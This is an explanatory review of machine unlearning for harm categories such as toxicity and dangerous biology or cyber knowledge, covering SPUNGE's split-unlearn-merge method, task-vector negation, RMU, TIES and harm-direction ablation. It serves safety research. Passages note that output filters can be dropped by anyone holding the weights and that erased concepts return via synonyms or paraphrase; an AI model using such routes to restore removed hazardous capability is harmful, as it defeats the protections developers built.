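# Can abstract harm categories be removed by splitting them into concrete parts?

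## What it means to split a harm category and remove its parts

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it no longer shows a chosen piece of knowledge or behaviour. Developers use it because large models learn from text and images gathered in bulk from the web, and so pick up unwanted material such as insults aimed at ethnic groups, sexual images and practical knowledge about weapons. Developers often want to remove a whole harm category, which is a broad class of unwanted behaviour or content such as hate or violence. Harm categories have unclear boundaries, so they are hard to target with a technique that works from examples. One proposal is to split the category into narrower, more concrete parts, remove each part separately and combine the results in one model.

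### Removing a behaviour from a trained model

An administrator can delete a record from a database because it is stored in a known place, but a trained model doesn't store its training data this way. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that training turns the data into patterns in the model's parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that determine its output), and that there is no clean way to pick out the parameters that hold a particular piece of information. The only sure way to remove a document's influence is to train a model from scratch on data that lack the document.

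The strictest definition of unlearning uses this retrained model as its standard. *Position*, a paper on how loosely researchers use the term (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), divides a training dataset into a forget set, whose influence has to be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else. A procedure achieves exact unlearning if the models it produces have the same statistical distribution as models trained on the retain set alone. It achieves approximate unlearning if the distance between the two distributions stays within a stated tolerance. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for procedures that meet one of these definitions. Work on harm categories mostly doesn't, since "hate" does not pick out a definite portion of the training data, and they would rather call such work suppression, editing or alignment. Researchers still use the term more broadly, taking a forget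 set to be any collection of examples of what should be removed and a retain set to be any collection of examples of what should stay.

Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, so most methods adjust the weights of the existing one. They do this by minimising a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, give the common form:

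total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The simplest forget loss is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, so each step makes the forget-set text less likely. On its own, this easily ruins the model. The retain loss counteracts the damage, either by continuing normal training on the retain set or by penalising differences from the original model's predictions on that set. λ sets the weight of the retain loss.

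In image generators, this is called concept erasure. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as removing a designated concept from a pretrained model while preserving what the model otherwise generates. *SELECT* (2025) puts many of the methods into one formula, in which the developer picks an anchor for the concept to be erased. If the target is "Van Gogh", the anchor might be "painting". The edited model should respond to the target roughly as the old model responded to the anchor, and its response to every other concept should stay the same. One test therefore measures suppression of the target, and a second measures preservation of the rest. A loss of harmless abilities on the second test is side damage. To build a retain set, Xiang and colleagues edit the concept out of the unwanted pictures, for instance by adding clothes to a nude figure, so that the model has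 an example of everything in the scene that should survive.

### Refusal and filtering

Refusal training also changes the weights, but it is meant to change the model's answers, not the knowledge behind them. The model learns to respond to certain requests with "I don't know" or a polite refusal. Ren and colleagues class this as suppression, in which the developer restricts the output and accepts that the model may still encode the material.

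Filtering leaves the model unchanged. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the molecular formula of the smallpox virus. The model may produce the formula, which a separate output filter then recognises and withholds. An input filter would have stopped the question before it reached the model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* that an image generator with a filter keeps its full capacity to produce unsafe pictures. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter.

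Whether a method changes a model's weights does not settle whether it removes a concept or only suppresses it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two things that an edit to an image generator might do. Guidance-based avoidance steers the model away from a concept it could still draw, while destruction-based removal lowers its ability to draw the concept at all. If a developer erases "dog", either mechanism would make the prompt "image of a dog" yield a picture of something else, so this ordinary test cannot tell them apart. How much the difference matters depends on the purpose. Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may require real removal, while controlling the output may be enough for harmful knowledge.

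### Why developers start from names

Rules about what a model may produce, and many of the requests developers receive, are written in category names. Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, observe that people who ask for deletion may have a person or an event in mind, whereas the standard methods expect particular sentences. Tracing the name back to the training data is hard because a concept is spread over many documents in ways nobody has mapped, and the developer may no longer have the data. Chen and colleagues likewise say that nudity and artistic styles do not correspond to an identifiable group of training images. In an image generator, the name is also convenient because the developer can type "violence" as a prompt and train against whatever the model draws.

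A category's name is a poor specification of what to remove. According to Chen and colleagues, erasing a concept by name tends to block the keyword, but synonyms or related words then bring the concept back. Cooper and colleagues count "toxicity" and "justice" among "higher-order concepts", which a model builds up from a great many examples and inferences, and they see no single obvious way to turn such a target into a task an algorithm can carry out. Yoon and colleagues ask what it would take to forget bomb-making. The model could lose only the step-by-step instructions, or the relevant chemistry as well. Choosing between these is a policy decision that someone has to make before adding any examples to the forget set.

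### The three-step proposal

Splitting is one way to take that decision in small pieces. Kadhe, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Split, Unlearn, Merge*, set out the procedure for language models under the name SPUNGE. It has three steps:

1. Split. The developer chooses an attribute of the unlearning data and sorts the examples by its value. For toxic text the attribute could be the group under attack, which gives one subset on women, one on Muslims and so on. Human annotations or a classifier supply the value for each example.
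2. Remove. The developer runs an unlearning method on each subset separately. Every run begins from the same original model, so five subsets yield five altered copies, each of which has unlearned one component.
3. Merge. The developer combines the altered copies into a single set of weights.

Any unlearning method works for the second step, and any merging method works for the third. Besides a subset of text, a component can be a keyword in a prompt or a direction (a vector in the model's internal activations that tracks a concept).

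Splitting helps because it is easier to collect examples of insults against one group than examples of hate in general, and easier to check afterwards whether the insults have stopped. After the split, however, the removal operates on the listed components rather than the category itself, and the remainder is whatever belongs to the category but to none of the components. In SPUNGE, an example whose attribute value is not on the list goes into no subset. Harm that was missing from the data to begin with is even harder to remove this way.

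### Three meanings of "abstract"

The case for splitting depends on concrete things being easier to remove than abstract ones. "Abstract" can mean at least three things here, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

"Abstract" can mean broad. "Vehicle" is more abstract than "car" because it covers more kinds of thing; machine-learning researchers call the broader category a superclass and the narrower ones its subclasses. "Abstract" can also mean lacking a clear physical form. "Sadness" is more abstract than "a cat" because a camera can record a cat's shape, whereas sadness appears in a picture only through signs such as tears or a bowed head. *On abstraction* (Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli, 2020), a study of more than 13,000 nouns, distinguishes the two as specificity ("furniture" versus "rocking chair") and concreteness ("justice" versus "banana").

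Specificity and concreteness can vary independently. In *Beyond concreteness*, Bolognesi (2025) repeats an older observation that "tree" and "black oak" are equally concrete although "black oak" is far more specific, and that "ponder" is more specific than "think" but just as abstract. Splitting a harm category always gives narrower parts, but those parts have a definite physical form only if the developer chooses the right divisions. For example, "contempt for immigrants" is narrower than "hate" but just as hard to draw.

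Some categories have disputed boundaries. Careful people who have read the same definition still disagree on whether a bitter joke, a quotation in a news report or a slur used by the group it once targeted counts as hate. Neither breadth nor physical form explains such disputes. Nudity is physical, and people still argue over classical statues and photographs of breastfeeding. Splitting hate by target group does little to settle the dispute, since the question about jokes comes up again for every group. Splitting it into particular acts, such as the use of a listed slur or a call for expulsion, settles more cases, but only because the list now determines what counts, and someone who disagreed with the boundaries before can disagree with the list.

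### Counting what is removed

A little arithmetic makes it possible to say how much of a category a split removes. Take all the real cases of the category and assign each one either to a single component or to the remainder. Let pᵢ be the share of cases that fall under component i, and rᵢ the removal rate there, meaning the proportion of those cases that the final model no longer produces. Let p₀ and r₀ be the same quantities for the remainder. The shares add up to 1, and the coverage of the list is 1 − p₀. Overall removal is then

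R = Σ pᵢrᵢ + p₀r₀

Suppose the components cover 85% of the category and removal succeeds in 95% of the cases they cover. Suppose also that 20% of the remainder disappears along the way, because unlearning insults against five groups has some effect on insults against a sixth. Then

R = 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.8075 + 0.03 = 0.8375

or 83.75%, noticeably less than the 95% that someone would report who tested the listed components only.

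Better removal of the components cannot close the gap, because even perfect removal would bring the total only to 0.85 + 0.03 = 88%. When all components share one removal rate r, the formula becomes R = r − p₀(r − r₀), where the subtracted term is the amount by which the remainder lowers the total. With r at 95%, that amount is 0.15 × 0.75, or 11.25 percentage points, and the total reaches 95% only if the remainder is removed at the same rate or there is no remainder. If r were 100%, a total of 95% would still require either removing two thirds of the remainder or shrinking it from 15% of the category to 6.25%. Past a certain point, then, the developer needs either a removal that extends well beyond its examples or a more complete list of components.

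The result depends on how the shares are measured. They might reflect how often each kind of case appears in ordinary use or how often it appears in a test set, and these can differ widely. The shares can also change over time. If people seeking the forbidden content switch to requests that still work, the remainder becomes a larger share of what they ask for. If that share reaches one half, the same removal rates give 57.5%. The removal rates themselves depend on how hard the tester tries, since content that a plain question no longer elicits may reappear when the question is paraphrased. R also has no term for side damage. A model too damaged to produce anything would score 100%, so R needs to be reported with a measure of the abilities the model retains.

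### Four ways the proposal can fail

The proposal can fail if some of the category remains after its components are removed, if the merge undoes a removal, if the harm arises only from combinations of components, or if a component extends beyond the category.

Part of a category remains after removal if the list of its parts is too short or the entries are too narrow. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a developer who deletes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data but leaves in photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. Missing parts are harder to notice in harm categories because nobody has a complete list to compare against.

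Merging can undo a removal that worked in a single copy. Each altered copy may pass its own test, but the rᵢ in the formula refers to the merged model. A model's task vector is the difference between its weights after and before a round of training, and the task vectors of two copies may push the same weight in opposite directions. Even without such conflicts, plain averaging weakens the changes. If five copies have each changed a different part of the weights, averaging them shrinks every change to a fifth of its original size.

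Harm can also come from combining things that are harmless individually. Cooper and colleagues point out that the contents of a high-school chemistry course are enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. The user may also supply some of the pieces. For example, someone who already has most of a recipe might need only the details of a single, innocuous reaction. Such cases belong to the remainder, and a longer list does not remove them when every entry one could add is legitimate by itself.

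A developer who adds those entries anyway faces the remaining problem, which is that a component can include material outside the category. Removing all of high-school chemistry would remove the toxic formulas, but also a subject that students need. To be safe about Spiderman, one could remove comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human figure. The risk is greatest with dual-use concepts, whose harmful and legitimate uses can be distinguished only by context. The usual protection is the retain set, but somebody has to choose what goes into it. Yoon and colleagues remark about tests of retained ability that what counts as useful, and how much of it one may sacrifice, depends on the application.

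## Splitting toxicity and dangerous knowledge, then merging the models

The most direct test of the three-step proposal comes from Kadhe and colleagues, who presented SPUNGE in a poster at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in summer 2024. They tried it on toxic language and dangerous scientific knowledge, using Zephyr-7b-beta and Llama2-7b, two open language models of about seven billion parameters that newer models have since surpassed. On every overall score they published, splitting the data and merging the resulting models removed more of the unwanted behaviour than unlearning everything together. It is harder to tell whether the splitting caused the improvement, or what happened to the parts of each category that nobody had listed.

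The removal step used task-vector negation and a method called RMU, and the merge used a method called TIES. Other researchers had developed all three for other purposes, and how the methods work affects what the results mean.

### Task-vector negation

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, write the task vector of a round of training as

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

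where θ_pre is the list of weights before the training and θ_ft the same list afterwards. Adding τ to the original weights reproduces the trained model, and subtracting it moves every weight the opposite way. To make a model less toxic, then, the developer trains a copy to be more toxic and subtracts whatever that copy learned:

θ_new = θ_pre − λτ

Here λ sets the size of the step. If training on insults raises one weight from 0.20 to 0.26, its entry in τ is 0.06, and negation with λ = 1 lowers the original weight from 0.20 to 0.14.

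Ilharco and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 Large, an early language model, using online comments with high toxicity scores. The original model gave toxic output 4.8% of the time, the copy trained on the comments 57%, and the model after negation 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9 on Wikipedia text. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed nothing, so the direction of the change mattered. Training with the sign of the loss reversed also eliminated toxic output, but perplexity rose above ten billion, so the model no longer produced usable language.

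### RMU

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It doesn't train a bad copy first. Instead it interferes with the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) and hands to the next layer. The developer picks one layer and draws a random vector **u** of length 1. As Kadhe and colleagues describe it, training then minimises two quantities:

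forget loss = average of ‖h_new(t) − c·**u**‖² over the tokens t of the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖² over the tokens t of the retain set

h_old(t) is the hidden state in the original model, h_new(t) the hidden state in the edited one, and c a fixed number that sets how long the target vector is. The total is the forget loss plus α times the retain loss. When the edited model reads about growing a virus, the later layers receive roughly the same meaningless vector whatever the passage says. When it reads harmless text, they receive nearly what they received before. For Zephyr, Kadhe and colleagues computed the losses at layer 7, changed only layers 5 to 7, and set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200.

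An early version, which Li and colleagues called CUT, used a more meaningful target than a random vector. For a keyword such as "bioterrorism", they took the model's hidden state for a prompt calling it a novice in the subject, subtracted the hidden state for a prompt calling it an expert, and pushed the model along the difference. They tested CUT on WMDP, their own set of multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Zephyr's score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on biosecurity and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity.

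Zephyr still answered college questions on biology and computer science, but it lost much of its knowledge of subjects close to the target, namely introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the retain set, which consisted of general Wikipedia text and so included no examples of harmless virology. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes methods of this kind for perturbing all features of the hidden state alike, even though harmful and harmless knowledge overlap there. It proposes perturbing only selected features.

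### Merging with TIES

After the removal step SPUNGE has several altered copies of one model. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, start from the task vector of each copy and combine these vectors in three steps:

1. Trim. In each vector, keep the largest entries (their standard recipe keeps the top 20%) and set the others to zero.
2. Choose a sign. For each weight, add up the entries from all the copies. The sign of the sum becomes the sign of the merged change.
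3. Average. For each weight, take the mean of the entries that have the chosen sign, ignoring zeros and entries of the opposite sign.

They then multiply the merged vector by a scaling factor and add it to the original weights. Trimming does little harm to performance because most of the changes training makes to a model are redundant. Across eleven tasks, Yadav and colleagues found that vectors trimmed to their top 20% performed about as well as complete ones.

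A small example shows how the result differs from a plain average. Suppose that a model has four weights, and that unlearning components A, B and C produced these changes after trimming:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Component B | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Component C | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Plain average | 0.5 | 0.17 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
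| TIES | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

All three components raise weight 1, and both rules give 0.5. Only B needs a change to weight 2. The plain average divides B's 0.5 by three, which may leave too small a change to remove B. TIES ignores the zeros and keeps the full 0.5. The same happens to C's change at weight 4.

The components conflict at weight 3. Removing A changes it by +0.3, while removing B and C changes it by −0.4 and −0.2. The sum is −0.3, so TIES picks the negative sign, discards A's entry and averages the other two to −0.3. The plain average is −0.1. Both rules move weight 3 in the opposite direction from the change that removed A, and TIES moves it further. If A's removal depended on that weight, A may come back in the merged model.

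Such conflicts become more common as the list of components grows. Yadav and colleagues found conflicts even between two models, and the share of conflicting weights kept rising as they added models, up to the eleven they tried. A longer list covers more of the category but makes the merge harder.

### What SPUNGE removed

For toxicity, Kadhe and colleagues used ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about 13 demographic groups, which human annotators had rated for toxicity. They chose five groups to represent different kinds of target: Mexicans, women, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people with physical disabilities. For each group, they unlearned the statements rated 3 or higher for toxicity in a separate copy of the model. They then merged the five copies with TIES. Finally, they had the model continue ToxiGen's test statements and used a classifier to count the toxic continuations.

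They also divided toxicity into explicit toxicity, which uses slurs and profanity, and implicit toxicity, which uses neither and may even sound friendly, as some stereotypes do. The implicit examples came from ToxiGen, and the explicit ones came from the source of online comments that Ilharco and colleagues had used. In another experiment, they split dangerous knowledge by field, with biology papers in one subset and passages on hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub in the other.

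| Split | Model and method | Measure | Original | Unlearned together | Split and merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five target groups | Zephyr, RMU | ToxiGen, % toxic | 20.48 | 14.61 | 9.89 |
| Five target groups | Zephyr, negation | ToxiGen, % toxic | 20.48 | 5.65 | 3.88 |
| Five target groups | Llama-2, negation | ToxiGen, % toxic | 15.95 | 4.26 | 2.96 |
| Implicit and explicit | Llama-2, negation | ToxiGen, % toxic | 15.95 | 8.42 | 4.81 |
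| Implicit and explicit | Llama-2, negation | RealToxicityPrompts, % toxic | 6.40 | 3.17 | 1.97 |
| Biology and cyber | Zephyr, RMU | Biosecurity, % correct | 63.55 | 31.26 | 27.57 |
| Biology and cyber | Zephyr, RMU | Cybersecurity, % correct | 43.63 | 27.62 | 26.47 |

In the experiments with target groups, splitting cut the remaining toxicity by 30% to 32%. The choice of unlearning method had a larger effect. On Zephyr, replacing RMU with negation lowered toxicity by about nine percentage points without any splitting, while splitting lowered it by 4.7 points with RMU and 1.8 points with negation. The choice of data also mattered. Llama-2 was slightly more toxic on ToxiGen after the split run on implicit and explicit examples (4.81%) than after unlearning the group data without splitting (4.26%).

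The gain on dangerous knowledge looks small because the unsplit baseline was already close to guessing. The original model's biosecurity score was 38.55 points above the 25% expected from guessing. Unlearning both fields together removed 84% of that margin, and splitting removed 93%. For cybersecurity, the figures are 86% and 92%. The baseline already alternated between batches of biology and cyber data in a single training run, so the comparison is between alternating the fields in one model and giving each field its own copy. But splitting lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, from 56.48% to 55.83%. The original model scored 58.15%.

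Kadhe and colleagues could not remove dangerous knowledge with negation without harming general performance, or get satisfactory results from RMU on Llama-2. SPUNGE can in principle use any unlearning method, but it can only improve on one that already works for the given model and category.

### Damage hidden by the average

To check for side damage, Kadhe and colleagues averaged scores on ten tests of general ability. In the toxicity experiments this average never fell by more than about one point, but Llama-2's score on one of the tests, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, fell much further. It was 15.01% in the original model, 11.44% after the model unlearned implicit and explicit toxicity together, and 4.16% in the split and merged model. The ten-test averages for these three models were 56.29%, 56.14% and 55.23%. The average changed little because GSM8K made up only a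 tenth of it and the score for truthfulness rose.

Splitting does not always cause this. In the run with five target groups, the model that unlearned everything together scored 8.11% on the same problems, and the split model scored 9.47%. Most of the damage there came from negation itself. The unsplit model lost almost half of its already poor arithmetic ability, yet its average was slightly higher than the original model's. Zephyr started much higher, at 34.42%, and no toxicity run changed its score by more than about one point.

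### Did splitting cause the improvement?

Each subset has fewer examples than the full set, so Kadhe and colleagues adjusted the training of the split copies to compensate. For negation on Zephyr, they raised the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁴. For RMU, they made two passes through each subset, with a rule for stopping early. Stronger training could account for part of the gain on Zephyr, but probably not all of it, because the reduction for negation on Llama-2 was still 30%, and the settings they list there include no higher rate for the split copies.

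Merging might also help regardless of how the data are divided. *NegMerge* (Kim, Han and Choe, 2024) averaged task vectors from 10 to 30 copies of an image model, all trained on the same forget set with different training settings. In two of three models, the average removed more than the best single copy did. The forget set was not split into components, so the benefit came from pooling several training runs. Kadhe and colleagues do not report the natural control for SPUNGE, which would be to split the toxic statements into five random groups, unlearn each group separately and merge the models. If random groups did as well as demographic groups, the gain would not depend on what the components mean.

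The SPUNGE paper also doesn't state whether the unsplit baseline was trained on the five chosen groups or on all 13. If it was trained on all 13, it covered more of the category and still did worse than SPUNGE, which would be a stronger result for SPUNGE than the paper claims.

### The groups left out

The list of five groups omits eight of the groups in ToxiGen, including African Americans. Kadhe and colleagues report separate toxicity results only for the five groups they unlearned. Toxicity fell for all five on Llama-2 and for most of them on Zephyr.

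The overall scores allow a rough estimate of toxicity towards the eight omitted groups. If the test covers all 13 groups about equally, as its description suggests, these eight account for 8/13, or 62%, of the statements. The merged Zephyr model's overall toxicity rate was 3.88%, so even if all of the toxicity was towards the omitted groups, the rate for them was at most 3.88 / 0.62, or about 6.3%. The original model's rate across all groups was 20.48%. Negation must therefore have reduced toxicity towards the omitted groups, unless the original model's rate for them was unusually low. For Llama-2, the maximum is 4.8%, compared with an original overall rate of 15.95%. With RMU, the maximum is 16.1%, so RMU may have had almost no effect on the omitted groups.

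In the accounting formula, removal in the remainder (r₀) appears substantial for negation and is unknown for RMU. The result for negation would make sense if insults against different groups rely on many of the same weights. A weight that all five copies change in the same direction keeps its full change under TIES, as weight 1 does in the example. But the estimate covers groups from one dataset, whose statements are similar in style and come from the same generator. It could be different for hostility expressed in other ways or aimed at people outside the 13 groups.

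WMDP's questions on dangerous knowledge cover chemistry as well as biology and cyber. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability, and Kadhe and colleagues followed their choice. Kadhe and colleagues could still have tested the merged model on the chemistry questions to see whether removing biology and cyber knowledge had any effect on chemistry, but they report no chemistry score.

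Li and colleagues tested generalisation within a single field using 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld from the benchmark as too sensitive to publish. Their unlearned models scored about as low on these as on the published questions, so the removal extended to more hazardous facts of the same kind. This is evidence that unlearning can go beyond its examples within a component, but it doesn't show whether unlearning also reaches a component missing from the list.

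*On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) reports hate-speech results for subgroups by gender and race, including accuracy and two measures of unequal treatment. However, it studies adding task vectors to classifiers, so it does not answer the question about removal. Nobody appears to have published a replication of SPUNGE or a test of it on groups deliberately left out of the split.

### Agreement between vectors

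*Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) applies a method similar to SPUNGE to image generators, where researchers usually erase concepts one after another in the same model. The method instead unlearns each concept in a separate copy of the model, then merges the copies with TIES. The rationale is that each copy stays close to the original weights, so the merged model should also stay close to them and keep its other abilities.

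TIES may not be the best choice for this purpose. Yadav and colleagues designed it for adding skills, and Kim and colleagues found it weak at removing them. They tried to stop CLIP, a model that matches images with text, from recognising the contents of a dataset, such as makes of car or types of land in satellite photographs. In the smallest model, negating the single best task vector lowered average accuracy across eight datasets from 48.13% to 23.63%, but negating a TIES merge of all the candidate vectors lowered it only to 26.21%. TIES also did worse than the single best vector in the two larger models.

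Their own method, NegMerge, keeps a weight change only if it has the same sign in every vector, and sets all other changes to zero. It reached 20.76%, with accuracy on a general image test about the same as for the other methods. The merged vector alters 5% to 10% of the weights. When Kim and colleagues instead kept only the weights with conflicting signs, they removed much less of the target. They conclude that the weights with consistent signs are the ones that matter for the forget set, while conflicting signs mostly reflect differences in training settings.

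That reasoning depends on all the vectors having the same target. Vectors for different components may disagree because the components require different changes. NegMerge would merge the trimmed vectors in the example into (0.5, 0, 0, 0), deleting the changes that only B or only C requires. Without trimming, an important change for one of five components would survive only if the other four vectors had the same sign at that position, which has a one in sixteen chance if the signs are random. NegMerge could still improve SPUNGE if the developer used it to combine several training runs for each component into a more reliable vector, then merged the components' vectors with a different rule.

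### When one update is much larger

All these rules can favour the component that changed the weights most. In the example, TIES dropped A's entry at weight 3 because the sum of +0.3, −0.4 and −0.2 is negative. If A's vector had been three times as large, its entry would have been 0.9, the sum would have been positive, and TIES would have kept A's entry and dropped those of B and C.

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (July 2026), Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small open model from Google, to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness, and another to refuse harmful requests even when the user disguised them. They then merged the two with equal weights by four standard methods, including plain averaging and TIES. The refusal copy had rejected 88.0% of the attacks, and the merged models still rejected 81% to 85%. But grading accuracy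 fell from 77.0% in the grading copy to 12.9% in the best merged model and 0.6% in the TIES merge.

The two task vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. But the refusal vector was four to five times as large in every layer, and its sign prevailed in 73.5% of the cases where the two vectors' signs conflicted. The refusal copy had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading copy on about 9,000. When Choudhary and colleagues cut the refusal data to 9,000 examples, three of the four methods still failed to preserve the grading. The fourth, a variant of TIES that drops entries at random, recovered 20.0% accuracy but lost most of the refusals.

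Low grading scores may partly mean that a model produced no grade at all, since guessing among four levels would give 25% and the original model scored 0.3%. Still, the merged models had lost the ability to give a grade. This matters for harm categories whose components differ in size. Hate data usually contain far more examples about some groups than about others, and if a merge gives every copy the same nominal weight, the largest update can determine how most conflicts are resolved. A developer could rescale the vectors to equal length before merging, an experiment that Choudhary and colleagues suggest but did not run.

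### Deleting one part exactly

Merging can also make removal exact if the developer plans for it before training. In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) train a separate copy of the model on each portion of the data, such as each user's posts, and add all the task vectors to the original weights. If a user later asks for deletion, the developer retrains that user's copy under identical conditions and subtracts its vector. This leaves the original weights plus the other vectors, which is exactly the model that would have existed without that user.

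TIES breaks this property because the sign it chooses at each weight depends on all the copies together. In the example, merging A, B and C gives −0.3 at weight 3, but merging only A and C gives +0.3 because their entries sum to a positive number. Subtracting B's vector from the three-way merge does not give +0.3. Kuo and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing one random sign for every weight before training and letting each copy move its weights only in the direction of those signs. They merged up to 2,500 models this way. To recover the accuracy lost in such a large merge, they also store a small mask for each portion of the data that selects which weights to use for that portion.

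The guarantee covers only what the model learned in these separate rounds of training. When a language model has absorbed hate from the web during its original training, there is no separate vector for that hate to subtract. SPUNGE addresses this harder situation but has no comparable guarantee, because it makes each of its copies with an approximate method.

### Separating the harmful part of an update

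Another way to limit side damage is to keep the category whole and split the weight change. The weight change from training on toxic comments, called a task vector, also contains what the model would learn from further training on any text. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) compared such a vector from Llama-2 with seven others, including vectors from models trained on physics books and on instructions. In each layer, they identified directions of change that the toxic vector shared with the others, subtracted that shared part, and negated only the remainder.

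Plain negation lowered the original model's ToxiGen score from 79.1 to 73.1, while their refined vector lowered it to 32.1. The average over four tests of general ability fell from 35.9 to 31.5 with plain negation, but only to about 34 with the refined vector. Plain negation had worked far better for Kadhe and colleagues, who used it to cut the same model's toxicity from 15.95% to 4.26%. The starting values show that the two teams measured toxicity differently, so their results can't be compared directly. Still, the results suggest that how well negation works depends heavily on how one trains the toxic copy and scores the output.

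Tang, Tan and Khanna took this idea further in *UNMERGE* (September 2026). They treat an ordinary trained model as if it were a merge of a forget part and a retain part, and try to recover the forget part. For each layer, they find a few directions that capture most of the activity on the forget set, and a few that do the same for the retain set. They then solve for a weight change that accounts for what the model learned along the forget directions, while penalising overlap with the retain directions and unnecessary size. Subtracting this change removes the target. Most of their tests are on classes of images, but they also ran a preliminary trial on a language model with three billion parameters.

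The method cannot work when the forget set has no directions of its own, as with a random selection of training examples. Tang and colleagues score this before changing the model, and the score predicts which requests will fail. If the score also proves reliable for harmful language, a developer could use it to check a list of components in advance and replace any that the model does not represent separately from harmless material.

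Damage to retained abilities can also be repaired after unlearning. *SAGE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) takes the finished update from any unlearning method and runs a small sample of retained text through the model to find the directions that ordinary abilities use most. It multiplies the update along each of these directions by 1 / (1 + λσ²), where σ measures how heavily the retained text uses the direction and λ sets how strict the correction is. It then scales up the result until the model forgets as much as before. This improved retained ability by about 5% on WMDP's cybersecurity material and by about 40% on a benchmark of books and news articles. Zhang and colleagues tested the correction on models that had unlearned everything in one run. A merged model also differs from its original by a single update, so the correction could also be applied to merged models, such as the split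 Llama-2 that lost most of its arithmetic.

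## Fifty-five harm directions inside a language model

When a component is a direction in a model's hidden states, the developer can delete it while the model runs, without retraining. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) tried this with 55 kinds of harm in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 55 directions were almost identical, and deleting all of them barely changed how often the model gave unsafe answers. The direction they share probably doesn't represent only harm. A study from September 2026 compared harmful and harmless prompts more carefully and found that some categories also have a harm component of their own.

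### Probes, directions and ablation

In Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden state of a token is a list of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads such a list and returns a score between 0 and 1:

f(x) = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the hidden state, w is a list of 4,096 weights, and b is a constant. The product w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and σ maps w·x + b to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until harmful prompts score near 1 and safe ones near 0, without changing the language model. The list w is also a direction, since a hidden state scores higher the further it extends along w.

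Ablation by projection deletes that direction from a hidden state:

x′ = x − ((x·w) / (w·w)) w

The fraction measures how far x extends along w, and the formula subtracts that much. Afterwards x′·w is zero, so the probe gives every input the same score. The model's behaviour changes only if the model was using that direction. A probe can find information in the hidden states that doesn't affect the answer.

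Deleting overlapping directions one at a time can restore part of a direction that was already deleted. Take the state (5, 5) and the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Deleting the first direction gives (0, 5). Deleting the second then gives (−2.4, 1.8), which again has a component along the first. To avoid this, a developer has to find the whole space that the directions span and delete it in one step. Similar conflicts occur in merging, where a change that removes one component can partly restore another.

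Steering is a cruder intervention because it adds or subtracts a fixed amount of a direction, which shifts every hidden state, even those that initially had no component along that direction.

### Fifty-five probes, one direction

Shah and colleagues used CatQA, a set of harmful questions in 11 categories with five subcategories each, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. For each subcategory and each layer, they trained a probe to distinguish 10 harmful prompts from 10 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Each probe took as input the output of the layer's attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The probes were 90% accurate on test data from the same two sources.

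That figure is based on very little text. Each probe had only 20 prompts, with every token counted as an example and a tenth of the data used for testing. The paper does not state whether the split kept each prompt's tokens together. If it didn't, tokens from one prompt could appear in both training and testing, which would make the test easier.

To compare the 55 directions in a layer, Shah and colleagues stacked them into a matrix and applied singular value decomposition. This finds the direction that accounts for the most of the vectors' total squared length, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. Each direction's share of the total is called its energy. In every layer but the second-to-last, the first direction had at least 95% of the energy. If the vectors were equally long, a typical one would lie within about 13 degrees of that direction.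 If the 55 vectors were unrelated, no direction in a space this large would have much more than 2%.

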